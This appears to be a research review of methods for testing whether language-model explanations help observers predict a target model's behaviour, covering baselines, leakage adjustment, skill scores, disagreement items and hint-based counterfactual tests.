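Changing the target can also change the baseline. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model so that its stated rules for refusing requests matched its behaviour. The training could change the stated rules, the behaviour or both. To test the result, they wrote 400 requests near the border between harmless and harmful, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict which ones the Llama model would refuse, with and without the Llama model's stated rule.

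Before training, the rules slightly hurt Gemini's predictions, with an NSG of −9%. Training the rules to fit the behaviour raised the NSG to 81%, while training the behaviour to fit the rules lowered it to −29%. The lower score makes it look as if the rules had become more misleading.

NSG fell because the baseline rose. After its behaviour was trained, the model acted more generically, and Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Together with the NSG figures, this implies that Gemini's accuracy with the rule was about 71% before training and 72% afterwards. The rules had become no worse as a guide, but Gemini could now predict more of the model's behaviour without them. Reporting both accuracies along with NSG is therefore safer.

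The 81% needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the model's most common response. If the model complied with most of the 400 requests, a rule that made this clear could greatly raise Gemini's accuracy without helping it tell one request from another. The comparison would show how much of the improvement came from learning which response was most common.

### Subtracting the target's habits

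*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) builds that comparison into its score. Its benchmark has nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour on maths, coding, safety and social-bias prompts. A model might have to say whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, how likely it is to answer correctly, or which of three edits would affect it most. The experimenters then run the model on the prompts to see what it does.

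In one example, a maths problem implied that a man called Alex weighed 498 pounds, and the experimenters added a note giving his recorded weight as 497. GPT-5.5 changed its final answer to fit the note in 9 of 10 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 3. All three had predicted that the note would make no difference because they would rely on the arithmetic. Going by each model's usual answer, this prediction was right for Claude and wrong for the other two. But it reads like a description of how a careful solver would behave, so Claude would have got credit for it even without using any information specific to itself.

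Raw scores on such questions can be very misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 0.95 by always saying "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore report a *skill score*:

skill = raw score − score of a simple rule based on the target's overall answer rates

The rule always gives the most common answer for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and the average for numerical ones. A skill of 0 means the model predicted itself no better than the rule did. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged +0.147.

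This removes credit for knowing the target's habits, because the rule already includes them. It doesn't remove credit for task knowledge, because the rule makes the same prediction for every question. Anything that helps tell questions apart still counts as skill, including knowing which problems are hard and which edits would mislead almost any model. Zeng and colleagues describe positive skill as evidence of "example-specific information", but information about a particular question need not be specific to the target.

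Suppose target A chooses each of the two options half the time, and the test is to predict which option it will choose. The simple rule scores 50%. The answer-key predictor scores 85%, so its skill is +0.35, although it has no information about A beyond the right answers. If the test is instead to predict whether A will be right, the simple rule is to predict "right" every time, which scores 85%, so the same answer-key predictor has zero skill.

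For two of the nine tasks, the rule's score is set at zero. In one, the model predicts the full text of its response, and in the other it edits a prompt to change its answer. A model can do fairly well at both with general knowledge. For example, changing a number in a maths problem would change almost any competent model's answer. In a separate comparison of seven open models, Zeng and colleagues note that these two tasks dominate the average skill, so much of the positive average comes from the tasks with the weakest baseline.

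The average also understates some abilities, because skill is a plain difference. A model whose answers change 5% of the time can score at most +0.05 for predicting those changes, even if it predicts every one, whereas NSG would give it 100%.

Zeng and colleagues don't claim that the score separates self-knowledge from general knowledge about language models. When they had models predict each other, they found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself.

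### How strong is strong enough?

How strong the baseline must be depends on the claim. If the claim is that an explanation contains information specific to its target, the baseline predictor should know at least as much about the task as the explainer does. Otherwise the explainer can raise the score by teaching the predictor about the task. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, targets such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 explained themselves to smaller models such as gpt-oss-20b, so they could have taught those models a lot.

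The prompt also affects how strong a baseline is. Poché and colleagues found that predictors generally scored lower when told to imitate a classifier even where they disagreed with it than when simply asked to label the text. A researcher who used the less effective prompt for the baseline and the better one for the explanations would measure a gain that the explanations did not cause.

Poché and colleagues avoided this by comparing each prompt with a matching one that left out only the explanation. If the predictor saw 20 examples of the classifier's decisions with explanations, the baseline predictor saw the same 20 examples without them. The improvements were mostly small, and were clearest for easily confused emotion labels, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors did worse without explanations. With one weaker predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern reversed. An explanation has more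 room to help on hard tasks, but the predictor also has more to learn about the task itself, so either could account for a larger gain there.

An even stronger baseline learns from the target's past behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does this by training two predictors on the same examples, one with explanations and one without:

gain = accuracy of the predictor trained with explanations − accuracy of the predictor trained without them

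*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this difference to compare several types of explanation. The second predictor can pick up the target's habits, its common errors and some of its peculiarities from the examples, so a positive gain means the explanations helped the predictor learn something it had not learned from the target's behaviour alone.

That is a good test of whether explanations are worth having when behavioural records are available, but it is too strict for testing whether they are specific to the target. Suppose an explanation correctly states that A, unlike most models, makes mistakes on leap years. If the training examples include enough of those mistakes, the second predictor will learn the pattern from them, and the explanation will get no credit.

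## How have simulatability studies handled what the observer already knows?

An observer who predicts a target's behavior using an explanation can also draw on ordinary knowledge of the task, and sometimes the explanation contains the answer. Since 2020, researchers have tried to keep both from affecting the score. The earliest studies compared the same observers with and without explanations. Later studies changed when the observer sees the explanation or which questions the observer answers.

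### Testing people before and after

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The targets were two small neural networks. One classified film review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other guessed from a person's record whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of the target's outputs and predicted its output on 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The explanations covered only the study examples, so they could not reveal the answers. In the counterfactual test, the students saw a case, its correct label and the target's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the case, first without an explanation and then with one.

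The targets were right 81% and 83% of the time, so students could have scored about that well just by giving the right answers. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by including equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. They also chose edits that changed the target's answer half the time, so always predicting "no change" would score only 50%.

In one item where explanations helped, the target had rated the line "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, which few readers would guess. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the funny moment. Three of six answers were right before the explanations. Afterwards five of six were right, because the explanations showed that "funny" had counted far more than "sucks".

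Before seeing any explanations, students predicted the target correctly 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income. Only two of the 20 comparisons across five explanation methods showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy. LIME, which estimates how far each word or feature pushed the target towards its output, raised accuracy on income by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of 8.8. A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. The other 18 changes ranged from −2.6 to +7.4 points. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one significant result in 20 by chance, so even the two significant gains are weak evidence.

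Every student saw explanations in the second round, so no group took the test twice without them. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from studying the examples again. The explanations could also have taught students about incomes in general rather than about this particular target.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

Later in 2020, Hase and colleagues used an automated predictor instead of people, and explanations written in sentences instead of word weights. They trained T5-Base, a small language model of the time, to predict the target's answers. During training they randomly left out either the question or the explanation, so that the predictor could later guess from both or from either one alone.

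They used these guesses to calculate *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS). An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor can get the target's answer from the explanation without the question. The researchers sort the test items into leaking and non-leaking groups, and work out the gain in each:

gain = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

LAS = ½ × (gain in leaking group + gain in non-leaking group)

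The subtraction removes credit for what the predictor could guess from the question alone. The equal weighting keeps the leaking group from dominating the score when it is larger. If 80 of a target's 100 explanations leak, for example, the leaking and non-leaking groups still each count for half the score.

| Group | Items | Right from question alone | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
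| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) | +25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 11 (55%) | −5 points |

Overall, accuracy rises 19 points, from 68% to 87%. LAS is only 10 points because it averages a 25-point gain when the explanations give the answer away and a 5-point drop when they don't.

The adjustment changed some conclusions, in one case reversing the ranking that accuracy alone would give. On a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, the predictor reached 92.3% accuracy with explanations from a model that justified its answers after choosing them, slightly above the 90.1% it reached with explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, while the human explanations scored 14.7.

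But by the predictor's estimate, most of the human explanations leaked: about 85% of those for the common-sense questions and about 97% of those in a second dataset, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With 10,000 test items, a leak rate of 97% leaves about 300 in the non-leaking group, and those 300 determine half of the score. Three of the researchers also checked a sample by hand and judged that 87 of the 214 explanations the predictor had classed as non-leaking did leak.

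A more basic objection is that averaging two groups doesn't remove the benefit of a leak from either one. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, pointed out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be high if all but one do. Suppose an explainer just states the target's answer on 99 of 100 questions. If the predictor gets 70% of those right from the question alone, the leaking group shows a gain of 30 points. If the one remaining explanation makes no difference, LAS is 15 points, about the same as for the human explanations. LAS would be 65 if that explanation turned a wrong guess into a right one, and −35 if it did the reverse.

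A milder form of this occurred in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022), which deliberately withheld inputs from an explanation generator. The task was to decide whether a sentence fits a picture. The generator's explanations had a LAS of 0.047 when it received the picture, the sentence and the target's label, and 0.068 when it received only the label. Explanations written without seeing the picture or the sentence could hardly describe how the target had reached its answer, but their wording often matched the label. For example, an explanation of the form "A is not B" usually goes with "contradiction".

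Sia and colleagues proposed a test that needs no separate predictor. They used the explanation to rewrite the question, then gave the target the new version. If a target accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is that a dog is an animal, the target should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The test correctly gave the weakened generators lower scores than the complete one. However, any competent model would accept the rewritten sentence, so a target can pass even if the explanation captures nothing particular to that target.

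### Withholding the explanation during the test

To deal with leaks, Pruthi and colleagues trained one predictor with explanations and one without, as in the 2026 comparison at the end of the previous section, then tested both on new inputs with no explanations. They compared this to graduate admissions, where an applicant studies past decisions to work out what a committee wants. Reasons attached to those decisions are useful if they help the applicant predict future ones, but a note that the committee received too many applications would not help.

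Their main target classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation highlighted the 10% of words that some method rated most important. The researchers also tried two fake explanations, one of which highlighted words at random. The other encoded the target's verdict by highlighting the first 10% of the words if it was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. A predictor that saw this code during the test could score 100%.

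The table shows how often two of the predictors matched the target. One was BERT-base, a language model widely used at the time, which learned to pay attention to the highlighted words. The other was a BiLSTM, an older and weaker kind of network, which learned to predict which words would be highlighted.

| Words highlighted in training | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
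| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Position code | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Target's attention weights | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The position code, which would have won under other tests, seriously harmed BERT-base's accuracy. The BiLSTM results are less reassuring. Random words appeared to raise its accuracy by 4.7 points and the position code by 6.3, although neither gain was statistically significant. Perhaps the extra exercise helped a weak network learn, regardless of which words were highlighted. If so, the best explanations account for only 2.3 points of their 7-point gain, the margin by which they beat random words.

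Taking the explanations away during the test prevents leaks, but the score still reflects task knowledge. Highlighting a phrase such as "poorly acted" can simply teach a predictor how to classify reviews. In another of the study's experiments, people provided both the verdicts and the highlights, and adding the highlights raised BERT-base's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% after training on 600 reviews. The predictor was learning human verdicts on films, so this gain was an improvement at the task. The gains from a machine's highlights could be of the same kind.

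The benefit of explanations also depends on how much behaviour the predictor sees. On a question-answering task, explanations raised the predictor's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples, by 2.9 with 4,000 and not at all with 16,000.

People did not clearly benefit from explanations in a separate study. Thirty crowdworkers read 40 reviews with highlighted words, then predicted the target's verdict on 20 without highlights, half of which the target had got wrong. Average accuracy was 75% for those who had seen random highlights, 69% for attention weights and 68% for LIME. The differences were not statistically significant, but the results provide no evidence that 40 explained examples are enough for a person to learn a target's quirks.

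### Scoring only the predictions made with explanations

In 2023, Chen and colleagues avoided direct leaks by testing each explanation on questions other than the one it explained. A language model wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation, and human judges decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", provided the judge knows that pigs are omnivores. Judges had to follow the explanation where it applied and use their own knowledge to fill the gaps. The score, called *simulation precision*, was the share of these implied answers that matched the target's. It left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer, about 40% of those in the study's general-knowledge task.

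On that task, where all the questions had yes-or-no answers, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges never made predictions without the explanations. Someone who knows that pigs have no hands might have predicted the target's answers at least as well without seeing an explanation.

Chen and colleagues checked that the explanations affected the predictions. On questions the model normally got right, they made it argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The drop shows that a bad explanation can mislead a judge, but not that the normal ones helped, because precision without any explanation could be anywhere between those two figures, or even above 83.4%.

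A second task, choosing which of two replies people preferred, had another problem because the judge, GPT-4, was sometimes also the target. Precision was about 92% in that case but 86% when the target was GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have explained itself better than GPT-3.5 did, but it may also have guessed its own preferences more easily.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the same general-knowledge dataset and added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers saw a question and the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) had given, sometimes with its explanation, and then predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them.

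The kind of follow-up question affected accuracy much more than explanations did. Without explanations, volunteers were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", and 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. Explanations changed accuracy by no more than 6 points on any of the seven kinds, but the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. One volunteer wrote that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a plausible detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

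Language models seemed to gain far more from the same kinds of explanation. The weaker of two automated judges improved by about 31 points and the stronger by about 15, mainly because the stronger one already predicted the target fairly well without help. These gains may be inflated, since the judges could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored below chance (40.5%) on one kind of yes-or-no question, so it may have improved partly by answering more often. On the items that people also judged, the automated predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for an automated judge is poor evidence that people would benefit.

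### Questions without right answers

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) illustrated the problem of task knowledge with an explainer that responds to every calculus question with a lesson on calculus. The lessons would help to predict any target that is good at calculus. They therefore avoided questions with objectively right answers.

The study used yes-or-no scenarios on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and requests for harmful help. Each scenario came from a template with five blanks, and the test questions used some phrases that did not appear in the training questions. The targets were two small open models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna. For each test question, GPT-4 was given the ten most similar training questions with the target's answers, either with or without explanations, and estimated how likely the target was to say "yes". It was never given an explanation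 for the test question itself, so no explanation could leak the answer.

The score measures how far GPT-4's estimate (p) was from the target's real probability of saying "yes" (y):

error = y × ln(y / p) + (1 − y) × ln((1 − y) / (1 − p))

A perfect estimate has an error of 0. If the target answers "yes" 80% of the time and the predictor estimates 60%, the error is about 0.09.

| Method of prediction | Error on Flan-Alpaca | Error on Vicuna |
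|---|---|---|
| Target's average answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Simple statistical model of the question text | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with examples only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with examples and explanations (four methods) | 0.09–0.10 | 0.08–0.10 |

None of the four explanation methods reliably beat the examples alone. Explanations helped in a few cases, such as lowering the error from 0.19 to 0.15 on questions that tested whether Flan-Alpaca would flatter the user. But Vicuna's own written reasons raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about its situational awareness. Ten people who made predictions on part of the benchmark did no better with explanations overall.

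To test whether GPT-4 was simply unable to use explanations, Mills and colleagues built an artificial target with a known formula. A vague but accurate description of the formula cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least when it predicted poorly without one. Its initial error of 0.54 was about five times its error on the real targets, and worse than always guessing the artificial target's average answer. Smaller improvements on the real targets might have been harder to achieve or detect.

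Opinion questions have no correct answer that an observer could already know, but models can share opinions too. Many chatbots refuse the same harmful requests, for instance. The two target models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, did behave differently on some topics. With examples alone, GPT-4's error on hiring decisions was 0.02 for Flan-Alpaca and 0.10 for Vicuna. This suggests the questions drew out some behaviour particular to each model, though it doesn't show how much.

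### When predictors solve the task instead

By 2025, ConSim had combined most of these ideas. It is an automated test for explanations that describe a text classifier's internal activity in terms of concepts. A language model reads a description of the task, 20 texts with the classifier's labels and, in some conditions, the concepts behind those labels. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 more texts. Half of the 40 texts are ones the classifier got wrong.

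In September 2026 Poché and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ConSim, published a replication with new classifiers, more datasets and four new predictors. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features, came first, while two older mathematical techniques, PCA and SVD, stayed near the bottom. The replication also covered LIME's word weights and explanations written in sentences.

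When the prompts used the real class names, explanations made little difference to scores, which the rankings did not show. For three of the four predictors, average scores were between 64% and 68% with or without explanations. Concept explanations generally added one to three points, word weights gave a significant gain for only one predictor, and written explanations gave no reliable gain for any. Predictors gave the same label 77% to 90% of the time whichever prompt they received, even if it contained only the task and the class names.

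With that minimal prompt, predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required matching many of the classifier's mistakes. On IMDB film reviews, however, they behaved like the answer-key predictor in the first section's example. Given only the class names, every predictor chose the correct label more than 90% of the time. Their agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53% under every prompt, about what the answer key would achieve when half of the classifier's labels are wrong. They did not imitate the classifier's mistakes even when given twenty labelled examples and a set of explanations.

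Poché and colleagues call this a shortcut, in which the predictor solves the classification task and makes only small changes in response to the explanation. They say the explanations may have contained little that was useful, or the predictors may have ignored useful content because classifying the text was easier. The results can't show which happened, and they don't prove that the predictors made no use of the explanations.

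### Hiding the class names

To prevent this shortcut, ConSim also ran the test with the class names hidden, replacing "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". Without examples or explanations, a predictor that can identify a biography as a surgeon's still can't tell which label to choose, so it should do no better than chance.

This created a different shortcut, which Poché and colleagues exposed with a baseline called *classes-as-concepts*. Its "explanation" for a label is just the name of the class, for example that Class_0 is associated with the concept "surgeon". This translates the label but doesn't show why the classifier chose it.

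With the real names visible, this baseline beat having no explanation by a negligible 0.002 on average. With the names hidden, it scored highest, beating prompts with no explanation by 0.138 and the best genuine method, sparse autoencoders, by 0.022. Once predictors could translate the labels, they could go back to classifying the texts.

About half of the labelled examples were classifier errors, so in a dataset with two classes they show almost nothing about which label means which. An explanation that supplies this translation therefore helps the observer a lot in this test.

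This casts doubt on what the original ranking measured, since most of the differences between methods appeared when the names were hidden. In the "dentist" example from the first section, a sparse autoencoder produced the words "Dentistry" and "teeth", which immediately identify the class, while SVD produced "Scholarship" and "Professor", which would leave a predictor unsure. The sparse autoencoder may have described the classifier better, but it would have won this comparison either way. Hiding the class names in the explanations too would not fully solve the problem, because "teeth" identifies the class as clearly as "dentist" does.

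Poché and colleagues recommend including classes-as-concepts, or a similar baseline, whenever a test hides the labels. If a method can't beat that baseline, there is no evidence that it does more than translate the hidden labels. They also advise researchers to include extra classifier errors, use several predictors and report each separately, and report effect sizes alongside statistical significance. Effect sizes matter because their own gains were often significant but tiny.

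Their final recommendation is to choose new or difficult tasks that predictors can't easily solve from their training. The replication did not use such tasks, and its predictors had almost certainly seen similar texts before. The predictors were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. A larger model that reasons might make better use of an explanation, or it might classify the texts so easily that it relied on the explanation even less.

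## Which test questions can tell the two apart?

In the A and B example, only the 180 questions that A and B answer differently can show whether a predictor has information about A in particular. On the other 820 questions, any prediction that is right for A is also right for B. The table lists the three predictors' scores on B alongside their earlier scores on A.

| Predictor | Correct about A | Correct about B |
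|---|---|---|
| Answer-key predictor | 90 of 180 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Common-error predictor | 90 of 180 (50%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| A-specialist | 140 of 180 (78%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |

The two scores in each row add up to 100% because there are only two options and A and B chose different ones, so every prediction matches either A's choice or B's. With more than two options, a prediction can match neither, and the scores can add up to less.

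The answer key scores exactly 50% here only because A and B are equally accurate. Suppose instead that A is right on 90% of questions and B on 70%, and that both are wrong on 5%. Then A alone is wrong on 5% and B alone on 25%. A is right on 25 of every 30 disagreement items, so the answer key scores 83% at predicting A without any information about A. A fair test needs equal numbers of disagreement items where A is right and where B is right.

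Ordinary tests contain few questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models of similar size on five sets of questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. In a set of 1,000 school maths problems, one model was right and the other wrong on between 142 and 216 problems, depending on the pair.

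Questions on which two targets disagree become rarer as models improve, because two targets that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of questions. A small test may have too few of these questions to be useful. If the targets disagree on 18 of 100 questions, a predictor that guesses at random could easily score anywhere from 27% to 73% on those 18.

### When the outsider is one of the pair

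Ashuach and colleagues used disagreement items to look for information a model has about itself. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a target would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's internal activity as it processed the question, and others used the activity of a different model.

The target's own activity gave no consistent advantage across the full tests. On disagreement items, it gave a statistically significant advantage for every target on every factual dataset, but none on maths.

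The advantage was small. In a version of the experiment with a fourth, larger model, the published figures imply that on one factual dataset the probe on Gemma-2-9B's own activity could tell a question Gemma would get right from one it would get wrong about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best outside probe. On disagreement items, the figures were about 53% and 50%, where 50% is chance.

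Disagreement items are also a problematic test for an outsider that is itself one of the two models. A predictor that simply copied B's answers would match A on 82% of the full test but on none of the 180 disagreement items. Predictions based on an outside model's activity can fail in the same way. Signs that the outsider will succeed usually mean that the target will too, but on disagreement items they suggest the wrong outcome.

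Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions and used the disagreement items only for testing, because a probe trained only on disagreement items could learn to predict the opposite of the outsider's own result. But a probe trained on all the questions will have learned that the two models tend to succeed on the same questions, and this lowers its score on the disagreement items.

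They also considered whether disagreement items are harder, but argue that extra difficulty would have hurt all the probes equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. The reversed signal could also make the outside probes lose more, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because maths items selected in the same way gave the target no advantage. A fairer test of an outsider would use questions on which the target disagrees with a third model.

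### Adding more of the target's errors

Disagreement items require a second target. A simpler method is to include more of the first target's errors. If *e* is the share of test questions that the target got wrong, then

score = (1 − e) × share of correct answers predicted + e × share of errors predicted

The answer-key predictor matches all of the target's correct answers and none of its errors, so its score is 1 − e. The common-error predictor also predicts 60 of A's 150 errors (40%), and the A-specialist predicts 50 (33%).

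| Questions in the test | Answer-key predictor | Common-error predictor | A-specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% errors, as in the original test | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| 50% errors | 50% | 70% | 67% |
| All errors | 0% | 40% | 33% |
| Disagreement items only | 50% | 50% | 78% |

Balanced samples, like those of Poché and colleagues, remove the answer key's advantage, but the common-error predictor still outscores the A-specialist however many errors we add. If the test consists entirely of errors and each question has two options, anyone who knows how the researcher chose the questions can also score 100% by always predicting the wrong answer.

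### What selection does to a test

Selecting questions that a target gets wrong also picks up questions where the answer key is wrong. Suppose a strong target makes 50 real errors on 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong on another 30 that the target answered correctly. The target will appear to have made 80 errors, and a predictor that can solve those 30 questions will seem to have foreseen the target's mistakes. Questions on which the two targets disagree are safer if researchers compare the targets' answers directly, since that requires no answer key.

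A selected test also no longer reflects ordinary use. The A-specialist's 78% on disagreement items is not how often it would be right about A in practice, which is still 90%. To recover that figure, we can weight each group by its share of ordinary questions:

0.82 × 92.7% + 0.18 × 77.8% = 90%

Readers can make this calculation when a study reports each group's score and share. Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis without the selection. Karvonen and colleagues filtered 4,433 claims about how prompt edits would affect Gemma-3-27B down to 1,294, mainly by keeping behaviours with a concrete cause. Their conclusions also held on the unfiltered set.

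The least obvious danger is randomness in the target. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time on every two-option question. Two runs of this model will differ on 18% of the questions (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is as often as A and B disagree, even though there is only one target. On each of these questions, one run gave the usual answer and the other gave the rare one. A predictor that knew every usual answer would score 50% on them against the first run, but 90% against a new run.

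Errors behave the same way. If A has a 15% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions wrong, its first run will contain about 150 errors. On a second run, A will get only about 22 of those 150 wrong. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme the next time. A researcher who combined the 150 errors with 150 correct answers would expect the answer key to score 50%, but it would score about 85% against the second run. Real targets' errors are more repeatable than this, but not perfectly repeatable.

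Researchers should therefore choose questions using one batch of the target's answers, then score predictions against a fresh batch and recalculate the baselines on it. The fresh batch also shows how many of the errors or disagreements were real.

Sampling several answers per question also helps. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone, and two batches of 10 by about 22. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses before and after each edit. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 points and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15, and they excluded edits in between. An AI agent then carried out each edit again from its written description, and about 90% of the results replicated.

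### Choosing the edits

In a counterfactual test, researchers or their AI tools write the test questions, and their choices determine how much task knowledge helps. Chen and colleagues asked language models to write follow-up questions whose answers they could "confidently guess" from the target's explanation. In one example from their instructions, a robot says that the Palace of Westminster cannot tell the time because it is a building, and the follow-up asks whether the White House can. The explanation implies "no", but anyone would predict that answer for almost any model without reading the explanation.

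In another of their examples, a more revealing one, the robot says that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. A robot that reasons this way should say that an elephant can't defeat a tiger, while general knowledge suggests it can. The robot's answer would show whether the explanation was a better guide than general knowledge. An explanation can only raise a predictor's accuracy on questions where it changes the prediction, as it does here.

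Edits can also stray too far from the original question. Mayne and colleagues give a third example of this in the same instructions. A model explains that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the two would not balance on a scale. The follow-up question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill.

The explanation gives the weight of the pea and shows that the model compares weights, but the predictor also needs the weight the model would use for a dollar bill. A predictor who knows the true weight, about 1 gram, will probably be right about any model that uses an accurate weight. If the prediction fails, the model may still have followed its explanation but used the wrong weight for the bill.

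Mayne and colleagues guarded against this with their two-feature limit and also included a mix of correct answers. When they allowed larger differences for one target, Qwen3-32B, the normalized gain from explanations fell steadily. This fits their concern about distant questions, though an explanation of one case may also be less informative about a very different one.

They also warn against edits that are too small, because changing one feature at a time can't show how a model weighs several features together. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. After the record was edited to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when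 they read the target's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

An outsider can often predict which edits will matter, even when the edits are well chosen. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, even the edits that had no effect were plausible, since the AI investigator had thought each of them worth trying. Three outside models saw only the conversation and a description of the edit. Given one edit that changed Gemma's behaviour and one that didn't, they would rate the first as more likely to matter about 80% of the time.

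### When a hint points to the right answer

A common edit adds or removes a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the target's answer changes as a result, the hint mattered. The first thing to check is how often the answer changes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used one group of hints that changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to exam questions 35% of the time on average, and another that changed them 16% of the time. Without balancing changed and unchanged cases, a rule that always predicts "no change" would score 65% on the first group and 84% on the second.

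A second problem, which Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in their own test, is that an outsider who can solve the question can often tell whether the hint mattered, even when the two outcomes are balanced. Their hints pointed to a random option, which was sometimes the right one, and they kept only cases where the target usually gave the hinted answer. A capable target would probably have given a right answer without the hint, so the hint is more likely to be the cause when the answer is wrong.

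Suppose a target gets 80% of four-option questions right, spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, and switches to the hinted answer 20% of the time when it would otherwise have chosen another. In 100 questions with random hints, it will give the hinted answer 40 times.

| | Hint made no difference | Hint changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted answer is right | 20 | 1 |
| Hinted answer is wrong | 5 | 14 |

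A predictor that outputs "the hint mattered" whenever the answer is wrong will be correct in 34 of the 40 cases (85%). If we balance the two columns, it will score about 87%, even though it uses no information about this target.

Karvonen and colleagues think this probably helped their outside predictor, Claude Opus 4.8. Their published error rates imply that Opus correctly predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour on about 83% of exam questions that included a hint, compared with 65% for Qwen itself after training to predict its own behaviour. A similar test used posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, with the user's own opinion as the hint. On that test, the trained Qwen scored about 87% and Opus 78%.

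We would expect this reversal if knowing the right answers had helped Opus on the exam questions. But Opus scored higher on both tests when the target was the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, so the comparison is only suggestive. The larger model also rarely said a hint had mattered, which lowered its accuracy.

Earlier studies often avoided the problem by using only questions that the target answered wrongly, whether or not the hint was the cause. Karvonen and colleagues could not do this with Qwen3.5-397B because it rarely gave the same wrong answer consistently, and when it did, the answer key often seemed to be wrong. Researchers with such a target could instead report separate scores for questions with right and wrong hinted answers. Within each group, an explainer could no longer tell which hints mattered by knowing the right answer, although it might still be able to by knowing which questions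 are hard.

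## What happens when the target is swapped or altered?

In a target swap, experimenters keep the explainer the same and score it against a different target's behaviour. If it scores just as well, its accuracy probably did not come from anything specific to the original target.

A fall in the score is harder to interpret. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a trained Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right explanation 63.8% of the time when the target was Llama itself, and 58.1% when the target was Qwen3-8B. Llama may have had better information about itself, or Qwen's behaviour may have been harder to explain.

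### Swapping in both directions

To separate these possibilities, experimenters need two explainers as well as two targets. They build one explainer for A and one for B, then score both explainers against both targets on the same questions. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Score on target A | Score on target B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer for A | 80% | 86% |
| Explainer for B | 66% | 80% |

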